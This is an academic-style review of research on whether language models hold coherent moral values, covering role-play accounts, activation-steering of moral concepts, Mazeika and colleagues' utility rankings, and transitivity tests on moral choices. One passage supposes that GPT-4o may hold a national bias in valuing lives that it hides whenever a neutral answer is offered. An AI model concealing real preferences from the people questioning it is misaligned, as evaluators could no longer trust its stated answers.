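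Libert and colleagues suggest that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with anyone's values. But they accept that two hypotheses fit their data. The agents may have an underlying policy that the wording distorts, or their behavior may depend on the wording with no policy behind it.

### One model, many characters

Different wordings may also bring out different characters. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot with a player in a game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot told to think of an object instead generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, without committing to an object, so many objects remain possible. If it has said that the object is alive and smaller than a dog, rerunning the game from that point might produce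 a cat one time and a mouse the next.

Shanahan and colleagues think of the character a chatbot plays in the same way. The conversation so far rules out some characters, and the model keeps the rest "in superposition" without settling on one. They add that the characters need not be explicitly represented inside the model.

On this view, the model that refused the dying mother 14 times and assisted 6 times may have played different characters, some who refuse and some who assist, so the 6 minority verdicts wouldn't be slips. Each character might have coherent values, but an average across the characters wouldn't describe any of them.

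Consistency within a conversation is only weak evidence that a character with values was there from the start, as the game of twenty questions shows. Once the model has written "refuse", text that fits a refusal becomes more likely, so the verdict may produce the character. Links between answers that share no wording would be stronger evidence. For instance, a model might assist the mother in the same conversations in which it defends a patient's right to refuse a blood transfusion.

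Experiments can test how many characters remain available. The five models that Madur tested varied their verdicts on at most 7 of 100 scenarios when asked three times, so an ordinary question seems to leave few characters available, or characters who mostly agree. The agents in Libert and colleagues' experiment already had a role, with a job and instructions, but paraphrases still reversed some of their verdicts. A defender of the role-play view can reply that a job doesn't determine a character's morals. But if any paraphrase can produce a new character, the view fits every pattern of verdicts and becomes hard to distinguish from the claim that the model has no stable dispositions.

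### Moral performance and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Julia Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) discusses how models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint, as summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). The roadmap's main distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. These definitions come from UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed the co-author Joshua May.

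Language models are trained on the standard dilemmas and people's commentary on them, so a good answer may be reproduced from the training data. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. They recommend testing models on cases that can't have been in the training data, and on families of cases that change one feature at a time. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its verdict for the surprise party and keep it when only the day changes, so a model that judged every lie wrong would fail the test despite being perfectly consistent.

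The format of the question shouldn't matter either. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they chose from a list or answered briefly in their own words. When that happens, moral considerations alone can't have settled the answer. They may still have played a part, because when the considerations are almost evenly balanced, a small effect of format could be enough to change the answer.

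Few experiments measure competence directly. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers and found that evaluations focus on whether models match human judgments. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) instead scored the steps behind a judgment, including whether a model identifies the morally relevant features, weights them and recognises when it needs more information. Models generally did better than non-experts on ready-made vignettes, but several did worse than people when the relevant features were mixed in with irrelevant details. We would expect this if part of the models' success on vignettes came from having the moral features pointed out to them.

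Greater general ability may not make a model more competent at moral reasoning. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026), which also scores the reasoning process, found that neither scaling laws nor results on mathematics, coding and science tests predicted how well models reason about moral questions.

### Moral concepts inside models

If a good answer can be a facsimile, researchers may learn more from what happens inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked there for the five concerns of moral foundations theory, which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They averaged the activations produced by about 200 short scenarios on one concern, say care, and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios:

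$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{care}} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{care}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{contrast}}$$

The result is a direction in activation space. If it captures care, texts that people label as about care should lie further along it than other texts. Yu and colleagues checked this with labelled Reddit posts in seven base models and the seven assistants made from them, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. All 35 combinations of base model and concern showed some separation. The gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so at the low end the two groups of posts overlapped almost completely. Post-training strengthened some of the directions and weakened others but didn't create them.

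The researchers then intervened. They added a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it answered a questionnaire about moral concerns:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{care}}$$

The model's care score rose when $\alpha$ was positive and fell when it was negative. The change was roughly proportional to $\alpha$ in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. The interventions also shifted answers to a different questionnaire about personal values and a question about political ideology, in line with patterns psychologists find in people.

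These experiments count against the idea that models only match surface patterns of moral language and have no organised moral concepts. But representing a concern is different from having it as a value. An anthropologist can tell which acts a community regards as impure without caring about purity, and a model has to represent purity to predict what people who care about it will write. A model that played many characters would need the same concepts. The base models contain these directions too, so if the base models' choices turn out to be incoherent, having the directions isn't enough for coherent values.

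The interventions show that amplifying the directions can change a model's answers, but not how far the model relies on them without intervention. The answers were also questionnaire ratings, and amplifying the concept of care may simply raise agreement with statements about care. The dying mother's case sets her suffering against the wrong of killing, and separate directions for the two don't show how the model weighs one against the other. The internal utility representations that Mazeika and colleagues report come closer to showing this, because they concern the value of whole outcomes.

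Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, examined which neurons are active while the model answers moral dilemmas. They ran 54 moral prompts through Transluce, a platform that attaches automatically generated descriptions to individual neurons. About 5% of the neurons it listed had descriptions related to ethics. Ranked by activity, the highest of these neurons typically came third for variants of the trolley problem and ninth for other prompts. Many prominent descriptions matched the setting of the story, such as railways, medicine or law.

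To explain this, Dasdan and colleagues hypothesize that the prompt's vocabulary selects a family of features, or frame, and that the model works out its answer within that frame. If so, retelling a dilemma in medical instead of legal terms might change the verdict even though the moral facts stay the same. They say their data don't establish the hypothesis. Neurons that respond to railway words will be active whenever a prompt mentions railways, whether or not they affect the verdict. Medical features may also be part of sound moral reasoning about a medical dilemma.

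The audit covers one small model, with one response per prompt and no interventions. Two of its prompts were identical except for spacing, which provides an accidental check on noise. They shared only six of their ten most active neurons, so differences of that size between other prompts needn't reflect a change of frame.

Dasdan and colleagues propose a criterion that combines intervention with rewording. It requires the features that carry ethically relevant information to cause the model's moral conclusions under every framing of the question. In the case of the dying mother, a researcher could weaken the features that represent her pain. If the model then refused more often under every wording, her pain had been counting in favour of assisting her. If the effect appeared under only one wording, the model would be representing her pain each time without consistently giving it weight.

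## The finding that larger models have more coherent preferences

Much of the case against the view that inconsistent models lack values rests on an experiment about general preferences rather than moral dilemmas. In February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, reported repeatedly asking 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer. Each larger model's choices mostly fit a single ranking of those states, while smaller models' choices fit one less well. If that result holds, a model that contradicts itself about the dying mother may still have stable preferences about outcomes.

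### From forced choices to a ranking

The researchers compiled 500 one-sentence outcomes, some involving the model itself ("You receive a kayak") and others involving the wider world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact that devastates Earth. Each forced-choice question presented two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asked the model which implied state it would prefer.

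For each pair, the researchers collected 20 answers at temperature 1, ten with one outcome listed first and ten with the other first.

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to test. An algorithm chose which pairs to test, first at random and then favouring pairs of outcomes whose values looked close and outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons. It stopped at 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, which required roughly 180,000 answers per model.

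The researchers fitted Thurstone's model to the resulting choice probabilities, using a separate mean and variance for every outcome, for a total of 1,000 adjustable numbers. A large variance pulls all of an outcome's choice probabilities towards 50%, which helps the fit accommodate outcomes that a language model ranks inconsistently. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the same method but gives every outcome the same variance.

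A fit with 1,000 adjustable numbers could describe noise, so the researchers tested it on randomly drawn pairs that they had held out from the fitting. For each pair, they checked whether the outcome with the higher fitted mean was the one the model had chosen more often. The fit's accuracy is the share of pairs it predicted correctly. Accuracy doesn't reflect margins, so a fit that predicts 55% counts as correct for a pair on which the model's choice probability was 95%.

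### What changed with scale

The 18 open and 5 proprietary models ranged from small Llama and Qwen models to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Mazeika and colleagues plotted most results against MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so "scale" in their conclusions means capability as much as size.

The version they presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 compares GPT-4o with a program that answers at random:

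| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Logarithm of the cycle rate | −0.484 | −1.61 |

Average confidence measures decisiveness as the share of answers that went to the more popular outcome in each pair, averaged over pairs. Random answers score above 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. Confidence rose with MMLU scores, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign that preferences become more complete.

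It is doubtful that the greater confidence of larger models shows their preferences are more complete. It shows that they split their answers less evenly between two outcomes, but a model that is indifferent between the two still has a complete preference by the paper's own definition. A forced choice also can't detect an incomplete preference, because the model has no way to decline.

The evidence on transitivity is more direct. The researchers sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated how often each model's preferences formed a cycle. The rate fell sharply as capability increased, to below 1% for the largest models. If the logarithm in the table is to base ten, GPT-4o's rate was about 2.5%, so not every leading model was below 1%.

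Accuracy on held-out pairs also rose with MMLU scores, with a correlation of 0.76. GPT-4o's accuracy of 92% is far above chance, and a model that chose by option position alone could not have reached it, because each pair appeared in both orders. This makes it hard to maintain that large models have no stable dispositions when choosing between outcomes of this kind.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes on three Llama models. The probes predicted an outcome's mean and variance from a weighted sum of the model's activations as it processed that outcome alone. For the 1-billion-parameter model, these predictions accounted for its choices barely better than chance. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they did almost as well as the values fitted directly to its choices. The larger model therefore encodes something close to an outcome's value even without an alternative to compare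 it with.

The model may need this information only to predict what people would write, as with the moral directions Yu and colleagues found. Mazeika and colleagues only read the activations, whereas Yu and colleagues at least changed them and observed what happened to the answers.

Two other trends suggest that the fitted values are more than a summary of the answers. When the options included gambles, larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

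The February 2025 version of the paper concluded that language models "form coherent value systems that grow stronger with model scale", and said this suggested "genuine internal utilities". The conference version keeps the conclusion but drops the word "genuine".

The trend doesn't show why larger models have more coherent preferences. All the models on the main list are chat models, and developers improved post-training during the same years that they built larger models. Larger models also ranked the outcomes more similarly to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models learned similar values from overlapping training text, but similar post-training could have the same effect.

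### What the method does with inconsistent answers

Averaging over both orders hides whether a model's inconsistency comes from the order of the options. If a model always answers "A", each outcome wins ten of the 20 answers, and the fit treats the two as equally valuable. If a model picks one outcome every time it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second, that outcome's choice probability is 70%, the same as for a model that picks it 70% of the time in either position.

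Dependence on the order of the options therefore lowers a model's measured confidence but is never counted as a contradiction. Refusals can be hidden in the same way. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the elicitation to study whether preferences guide behaviour, counts each unusable answer as half a vote for each option.

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues defend the averaging. They argue that always picking the same letter is how a model expresses indifference when the prompt doesn't let it declare a tie. They found order effects are rare in large models and occur on pairs without a clear favourite. On such pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B".

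The paper's main illustration is a choice between $3,000 and a car. GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. GPT-4o clearly responds to the amount, and its answers depend on position only somewhere between those two sums. Averaging over both orders also improved accuracy on held-out pairs across a wide range of models, which the paper calls strong evidence for its interpretation.

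A bias towards one letter would produce the same results. Suppose GPT-4o mildly prefers the car to some sum of money, with log odds of 1, so that without bias it would choose the car 73% of the time. Suppose also that a constant bias adds 3 to the log odds of answering "A". It then chooses the car 98% of the time when the car comes first and 12% when it comes second, so it nearly always answers "A" even though it isn't indifferent. Averaging the two orders gives 55%, which still favours the car but greatly understates the preference. Averaging would also improve the fit, because it removes most of the bias whatever its origin.

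The example also can't distinguish indifference from incomparability, because the steps to $1,000 and $10,000 are too large for a small-improvement test. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, it might be unable to compare the money with the car, or the letter bias might outweigh a small difference.

The explanation hardly matters for building a ranking because, as Mazeika and colleagues say, the test is whether the averaged choices fit one. It matters more to someone who asks for a verdict, because they see the options in only one order and may get the opposite answer from someone who sees them in the other. Order effects also don't account for all the inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports violations of transitivity beyond sampling noise even when the prompt and the order stay fixed.

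Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the fitted values depend on the wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, changed the option labels, and put the questions after an unrelated programming task with long stretches of code. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the values from different versions correlated strongly. Of these changes, only the programming task gave the model a job to do. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tests whether the values also stay the same across the contexts in which people deploy models.

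### A scale with a neutral midpoint

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, objected that a forced choice can create the preferences that researchers then report. They challenged the study's most widely quoted result, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Mazeika and colleagues had derived this rate from choices between outcomes that involved different numbers of people from different countries. For each country $X$, they fitted a curve to the value of $N$ lives:

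$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X$$

The researchers then calculated how many lives from one country a model treats as equal in value to a given number from another. According to the paper, a model may deny valuing lives differently by country when asked directly, and the preference shows only in the pattern across many choices.

Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save one person from one country or one person from another. They tested all 55 pairs of the 11 countries from the original analysis, presenting each pair in both orders, with three repeats. In one version, GPT-4o rated its preference on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. In the other, they removed the midpoint, so all four remaining ratings favoured one of the two people.

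On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries received the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers result largely from how researchers ask, and that they don't reveal stable preferences.

The experiment is good evidence against reading the forced ranking of countries as GPT-4o's considered view, but weaker evidence against coherence in general. An 11-way tie is a coherent ranking, and GPT-4o gave it every time. Khan and colleagues tested one model on one topic, where fairness obviously favours a tie. They didn't offer a neutral option for choices such as a kayak against an asteroid impact, where there is little reason to expect GPT-4o to choose it. They also say that their results don't make evaluations of this kind fundamentally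 invalid.

Two explanations of the forced ranking remain. GPT-4o may value the lives equally and let some slight association break the tie when it has to choose, or it may have a real bias that it hides when a neutral answer is available. Testing unequal numbers of lives would help to separate these explanations, but Khan and colleagues compared only one life with one life. If the ranking only breaks ties, GPT-4o should save five Americans over one Japanese person when forced to choose.

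Even a preference weak enough to be a tie-breaker can produce an exchange rate of ten to one. Suppose that $a$ is 0.2 for both countries and that each outcome's value has a variance of 1. A rate of ten to one then requires a gap in value of $0.2 \times \ln 10$, or 0.46, between one Japanese and one American life. With that gap, the model would save one Japanese person over one American 63% of the time, and two Americans over one American only 54% of the time. The large exchange rate would come mostly from the model's weak response to the number of lives. If $a$ is larger, the same rate implies a stronger preference between countries, so we can't tell from the rate alone how biased the model is.

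On the ambiguity reading, a model should express a tie when it can. GPT-4o gave a neutral answer every time here, whereas the models that Dickerson and colleagues tested on kidney patients rarely chose to flip a coin. This may be because nationality gives no reason to save one person over another, while the kidney patients differed in ways that do, such as age. Models may have learned to declare a tie when nothing relevant separates two people, but to pick a side when there are reasons on both sides.

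### Distant outcomes and close dilemmas

A model can have coherent preferences over the 500 outcomes and still give unstable verdicts on dilemmas, because the two kinds of test use very different pairs. Mazeika and colleagues calculated accuracy on random pairs from a varied list, and the outcomes in most of those pairs are far apart in value. Researchers who study dilemmas choose ones whose options are close in value, as Scherrer and colleagues did with their ambiguous scenarios.

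The table below uses Thurstone's formula to show how much this matters. It assumes that every option has a variance of 1, so the choice probability depends only on the gap between the two means. The last column gives that probability after an irrelevant change, such as a new wording, reduces the gap by 1.

| Gap between the means | Choice probability | Two runs disagree | Choice probability after the change |
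| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 64% | 46% | 36% |
| 1 | 76% | 36% | 50% |
| 2 | 92% | 14% | 76% |
| 3 | 98% | 3% | 92% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.5% | 98% |

The same change reverses the majority verdict when the gap is 0.5 but is barely noticeable when the gap is 4. If refusing to help the dying mother beats assisting by 0.5, the model's answers to that question will look erratic, even though it has one fixed ranking and would almost never choose the asteroid over the kayak.

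How common close pairs are depends on how widely the outcomes differ. Suppose that their means follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The average confidence over random pairs is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(s)}{\pi}$$

With $s = 3$, this comes to 89.8%, close to GPT-4o's 90.3%. Half of all random pairs would then differ by more than 2.9, and a gap of 2.9 corresponds to a choice probability of 98%. Only 14% of pairs would split more evenly than 70:30, but a set of dilemmas could consist entirely of such pairs.

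These numbers also limit what an accuracy of 92% can show. A ranking that predicted the closest 14% of pairs no better than a coin toss, and all the others perfectly, would score 93% on random pairs. GPT-4o's result is therefore equally compatible with a steady ranking of close options that noise obscures and with no stable preference between them. The accuracy shows that GPT-4o has broad preferences, but any of the three readings could still be correct for a hard dilemma.

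High correlations between versions of the prompt have the same limitation. Suppose rewording the question moves each outcome's mean by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the means have a standard deviation of 3, the means before and after rewording will still correlate at about 0.99. Yet the rewording would reverse the majority choice on about 19% of the pairs whose original gap was 0.5, and almost never on pairs with a typical gap of 2.9.

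The choice of pairs can't explain every unstable verdict. Some small models changed their answers to clear moral questions when Shaw and colleagues put an unrelated story before them. The options in those questions were far apart, so the changes weren't due to near-ties. They fit the trend with scale, since Mazeika and colleagues also found the least coherent preferences in the weakest models.

### Preferring an outcome and judging an act

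Mazeika and colleagues asked which state of the world a model would prefer, whereas researchers who use moral dilemmas ask which act is right. Someone can prefer that five people survive rather than one and still think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save the five.

A model might always prefer a world in which the mother's suffering has ended to one in which it continues for three more months, and still waver over whether her child may end it, because that verdict also depends on how much weight the model gives the prohibition on killing. Stable preferences over outcomes would settle the verdict only if the model judged acts purely by their results. A model could also refuse to help with any killing, however the request is worded, and still have cyclic preferences among kayaks, horses and cloud storage.

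In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that moral constraints are hard to represent in their framework. To represent a rule against killing whatever the benefits, they would have to give killing an infinitely negative value. One killing and two killings would then have the same value, although someone who accepts the rule can still think that two are worse. They conclude that utilities are necessary but not sufficient for a complete account of value.

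The list of outcomes contains little that would test such a rule. Of the 20 examples in the paper, 12 are gifts, jobs or tasks for the model, such as receiving a horse or spending an hour on an essay about Hume. Most of the rest are public events, including a rise in interest rates and a sporting record, and none of the 20 describes one person wronging another.

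## Whether moral choices fit one ranking, several or none

Mazeika and colleagues found few cycles among outcomes such as gifts and public events. Two studies from 2026 looked for cycles in moral judgments, where a model has to decide which of two wrongs is worse or which of two people should die. Both found that a single ranking often fits a model's choices badly. Their findings differ on whether a mixture of several rankings fits better, partly because they define fit differently.

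### Three conditions on choice probabilities

Let $p_{xy}$ be the probability that a model judges x worse than y. The least demanding condition, weak stochastic transitivity, looks only at majorities:

$$\text{if } p_{xy} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \text{ and } p_{yz} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \text{ then } p_{xz} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If this holds for every three options, the model's majority choices fit one ranking, however narrow the majorities are.

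Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts their size. Under the same two assumptions, it requires

$$p_{xz} \ge \max(p_{xy},\, p_{yz})$$

If y ranks between x and z, then x and z are further apart than either is from y, so the model should choose between x and z at least as decisively as it chooses between either of them and y.

The mixture condition describes a chooser who holds several rankings and draws one of them for each judgment. For every three options, such a chooser must satisfy

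$$p_{xy} + p_{yz} - p_{xz} \le 1$$

This is because, for any single ranking, each term is 1 if the ranking agrees with it and 0 if not. If the ranking puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z, and the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Otherwise at most one of the first two terms is 1, so the sum can't exceed 1. A mixture's sum is an average of the sums for its rankings, so it can't exceed 1 either. With up to five options, these inequalities also guarantee that some mixture fits, but with six or more, further conditions are needed.

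Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a brain study by Kalenscher and colleagues, describe weak transitivity and the mixture condition as two ways to capture variable behaviour. On the first, the chooser has one ranking and makes errors. On the second, the ranking itself changes. Choices can meet either condition without the other:

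| $p_{xy}$ | $p_{yz}$ | $p_{xz}$ | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | yes | no | no |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | no | no | yes |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes | yes | yes |

The first row is a Bradley-Terry chooser. In the second, the majorities fit the ranking xyz, but no mixture of rankings produces these percentages. If x beats y in 90% of draws and y beats z in 90%, both must hold in at least 80% of draws, so x must beat z at least 80% of the time. The third row is the earlier example of a chooser who draws on three rankings equally often, here xyz, yzx and zxy. Its majorities form a cycle.

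The chooser in the last row tosses a coin and passes all three tests. The mixture inequality always holds when every probability lies between one third and two thirds, because the sum is then at most 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A model with no preferences would therefore pass the mixture test, so passing is weak evidence that a model holds several rankings.

### Choosing the worse of two wrongs

Wasson and colleagues applied these ideas to seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. They took one-sentence descriptions of violations from an existing collection, in which people had rated how wrong each act was. For instance, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care), a man stops his wife from leaving home (liberty), and the US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty). The researchers grouped the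 violations into six blocks, from the most to the least severe. Each block has seven violations, one for each principle, which make 21 pairs. The researchers presented every pair to each model in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities per model.

The researchers tested each set in three ways. A set fits one ranking weakly if its majorities contain no cycle, and decisively if the model also gives at least 90% to the higher-ranked violation in every pair. For the mixture test, the researchers listed all 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles and used a computer to search for weights that reproduce the 21 probabilities.

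The last column below counts the sets that fit neither one ranking nor a mixture, which follows from the set-by-set results in the paper.

| Model | One ranking, weakly | One ranking, decisively | A mixture | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
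| All 60 sets | 36 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) | 24 (40%) |

A pass rate of 60% on the weak test is far higher than luck would produce. There are about 2.1 million ways to pick a winner in each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them (0.24%) fit a ranking. If the majority choices were random, we would expect none of the 60 sets to pass. Even Llama 4, with four passes out of 12, isn't choosing at random. The rankings needn't be moral, though. If the researchers listed the seven violations in a fixed order, a bias towards one position could also produce a ranking.

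The models differ a lot. DeepSeek's choices fit one ranking almost as often as GPT-5.2's but never decisively, so at least one pair in each of its sets is fairly close. If the ambiguity reading is right, we should expect this from a model judging wrongs of similar severity.

The mixture results are harder to interpret. All 13 sets that fit a mixture also fit one ranking weakly, so the pattern in the third row of the earlier table, where proper rankings combine into a majority cycle, never appeared. Wasson and colleagues consider the low rate of 22% weak evidence that the models sample from several rankings.

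But a model with one clear ranking can also fail this test. Probabilities of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.99 give a sum of 1.008, which is over the limit, although the model follows the ranking xyz almost perfectly. Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-5.2 in the fourth block, where it gave the same ranking decisively in both presentation orders but passed the mixture test in only one. The search allowed for rounding but not for small departures like these, so we shouldn't conclude that a model has no ranking when a decisive set fails.

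GPT-5.2 failed the weak test twice, both times in the second block. With the options in either order, its choices formed a cycle among the same three acts: a boy tells a woman that she looks just like her overweight bulldog, a staff member talks over the mayor's speech, and a former general says he would never buy an American product. DeepSeek also had a cycle among these three acts in both orders. Sampling noise can't be the cause, because the researchers read the probabilities directly, and option order can't be the whole explanation, because the cycle appears in both orders. This is the study's best candidate for a stable cycle, but the test counts a cycle of 51% majorities the same as one of 95%, so the three acts may be nearly tied.

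### When the two situations swap places

The paper's most damaging result concerns presentation order. For each model and block, Wasson and colleagues compared the result when one violation was Situation 1 with the result when it was Situation 2. The ranking or the set of violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons.

That figure combines two very different patterns. When GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek produced a ranking in both orders, its two rankings disagreed on at most three of the 21 pairs. In the first block, for example, GPT-5.2 swapped only authority and sanctity. An ordinary position effect would cause small changes like this among nearly tied options.

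The other three models, Llama 4, Gemini and Grok, nearly reversed their rankings when the order changed. In the five cases where one of them produced a ranking in both orders, the two rankings disagree on 17 to 20 of the 21 pairs. Physical care came first or second in 28 of the study's 36 rankings. The eight exceptions are the eight rankings that these three models gave in the reversed order, all of which put loyalty in the top three and physical care in the bottom three.

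A position effect seems unlikely to have caused this. A pull towards one position flips a verdict only when it outweighs the moral difference between the two options. A pull strong enough to flip nearly every pair would also have decided nearly every pair in the original order, so the original ranking would repeat the order in which the researchers listed the violations. Yet Grok's original ranking in the first block is almost the same as GPT-5.2's, which hardly depends on order.

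Grok's only decisive set is one of the inverted ones. Taken at face value, Grok gave at least a 90% probability that the ambassador's jokes were morally worse than the man's keeping his wife from leaving home, but a data error may be a better explanation. If the analysis matched the labels "1" and "2" to the wrong situations in the reversed condition for these three models, their rankings would be inverted in this way. It should be possible to check this using the published probabilities. Until someone does, the small shifts in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek are safer evidence about order effects than the total of 26 out of 30.

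### How averaging changes the answer

Researchers who study moral judgment often average over question forms before they look for a ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, and the principles in between moved by at most one place. Only Llama 4 still had cycles, in 11 of the 35 groups of three principles.

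Averaging makes four models from different developers appear to share a moral hierarchy, which Wasson and colleagues call an aggregation artifact because the individual sets are much less orderly. They also say that the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave in the fourth block in both orders.

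Gemini is the extreme case, since none of its 12 sets fits a mixture but their average does. Suppose a model's probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 in one order and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 in the other. The second set is the first with every preference reversed, and both break the mixture condition. Their average is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which passes any test. Gemini's rankings did invert between orders, so its average probably passed in part because opposite answers cancelled out.

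If several sets of choice probabilities each fit a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because a mixture of mixtures is itself a mixture. Averaging can, however, create or remove a fit to a single ranking. Wasson and colleagues give an example with the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C. These are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a ranking, but their average of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 forms a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A cycle in averaged data therefore doesn't show that the model ever had cyclic preferences.

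Whether averaging is a mistake depends on the question. Averaging over both orders helps to remove position effects, but averaging over the six blocks combines different cases. In the first block, the fairness violation is a professor marking down a student he dislikes, and in the sixth it is a tenant bribing a landlord for an early repaint. A sensible judge could rank fairness differently in the two. The average then gives real information about a tendency across cases, but it isn't a ranking that the model applies to any of them.

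Even when read as a tendency, the averaged ranking may reflect how severe the acts seem to people rather than how the model ranks principles. People rated the physical-care violation as more severe than the loyalty violation in every block. A model that ranked acts purely by how bad people think they are would also tend to put physical care near the top and loyalty at the bottom.

### People on the same kind of test

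Wasson and colleagues borrowed their design from an experiment on people. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues tested the choices of 28 people against the same conditions. Everyone's choices were consistent with both one ranking plus errors and a mixture of rankings, but the version of the one-ranking account that allows only low error rates performed poorly. A statistical comparison favored the mixture, so they conclude that people have transitive but uncertain moral preferences.

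People's apparent advantage, 28 out of 28 people against 36 out of 60 sets, may partly reflect a more lenient test. Researchers have to estimate a person's choice probabilities, so they reject a condition only when the answers differ from it by more than chance would plausibly explain. They know a model's probabilities almost exactly, so they count any violation.

Suppose a person's true probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, which no mixture can produce, and the person answers each question 20 times. The expected sum is 1.2, which is 0.2 over the limit, but the standard error is about 0.15. Chance could easily produce an excess of that size, so the person would usually count as consistent with a mixture. A language model with the same probabilities would count as failing. A fair comparison would draw 20 answers per pair from each model and apply the human test to them.

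The human data show that variable choices are normal in this kind of task. Models met the decisive standard in only 13% of sets, but people also failed it, so this result doesn't distinguish models from people who have values.

### A test that rejects one noisy ranking

The second study, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reaches a different conclusion about mixtures. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that a model is more like a "parliament of thoughts", in which several coherent rankings each determine some of its choices, than like an agent with noisy preferences. This is close to the role-play view, with rankings in place of characters.

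Seven open-weight models each completed four tasks with 50 items per task. The moral task used pedestrians from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on self-driving cars. Each item was a type of person, such as a male executive, sometimes with a crossing signal that showed whether they were obeying the law. The model had to say which of two people should be sacrificed. In the other tasks, it had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the more populous of two American cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, and the models answered each version more than once.

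The researchers first tested strong transitivity. For every three items, they measured how far the choice probability for the pair ranked furthest apart fell short of the larger of the other two pairs' probabilities, counting zero if it didn't. Random sampling alone produces some shortfall, so they also simulated 1,000 data sets in which a single ranking, plus noise, generated all the choices. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones. This also held when they analyzed one wording and one order at a time, so pooling different prompts didn't cause the excess.

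Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices, even allowing for noise. Their test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They write that every random utility model satisfies strong transitivity, but a model can violate it if the utilities of some options vary more than those of others.

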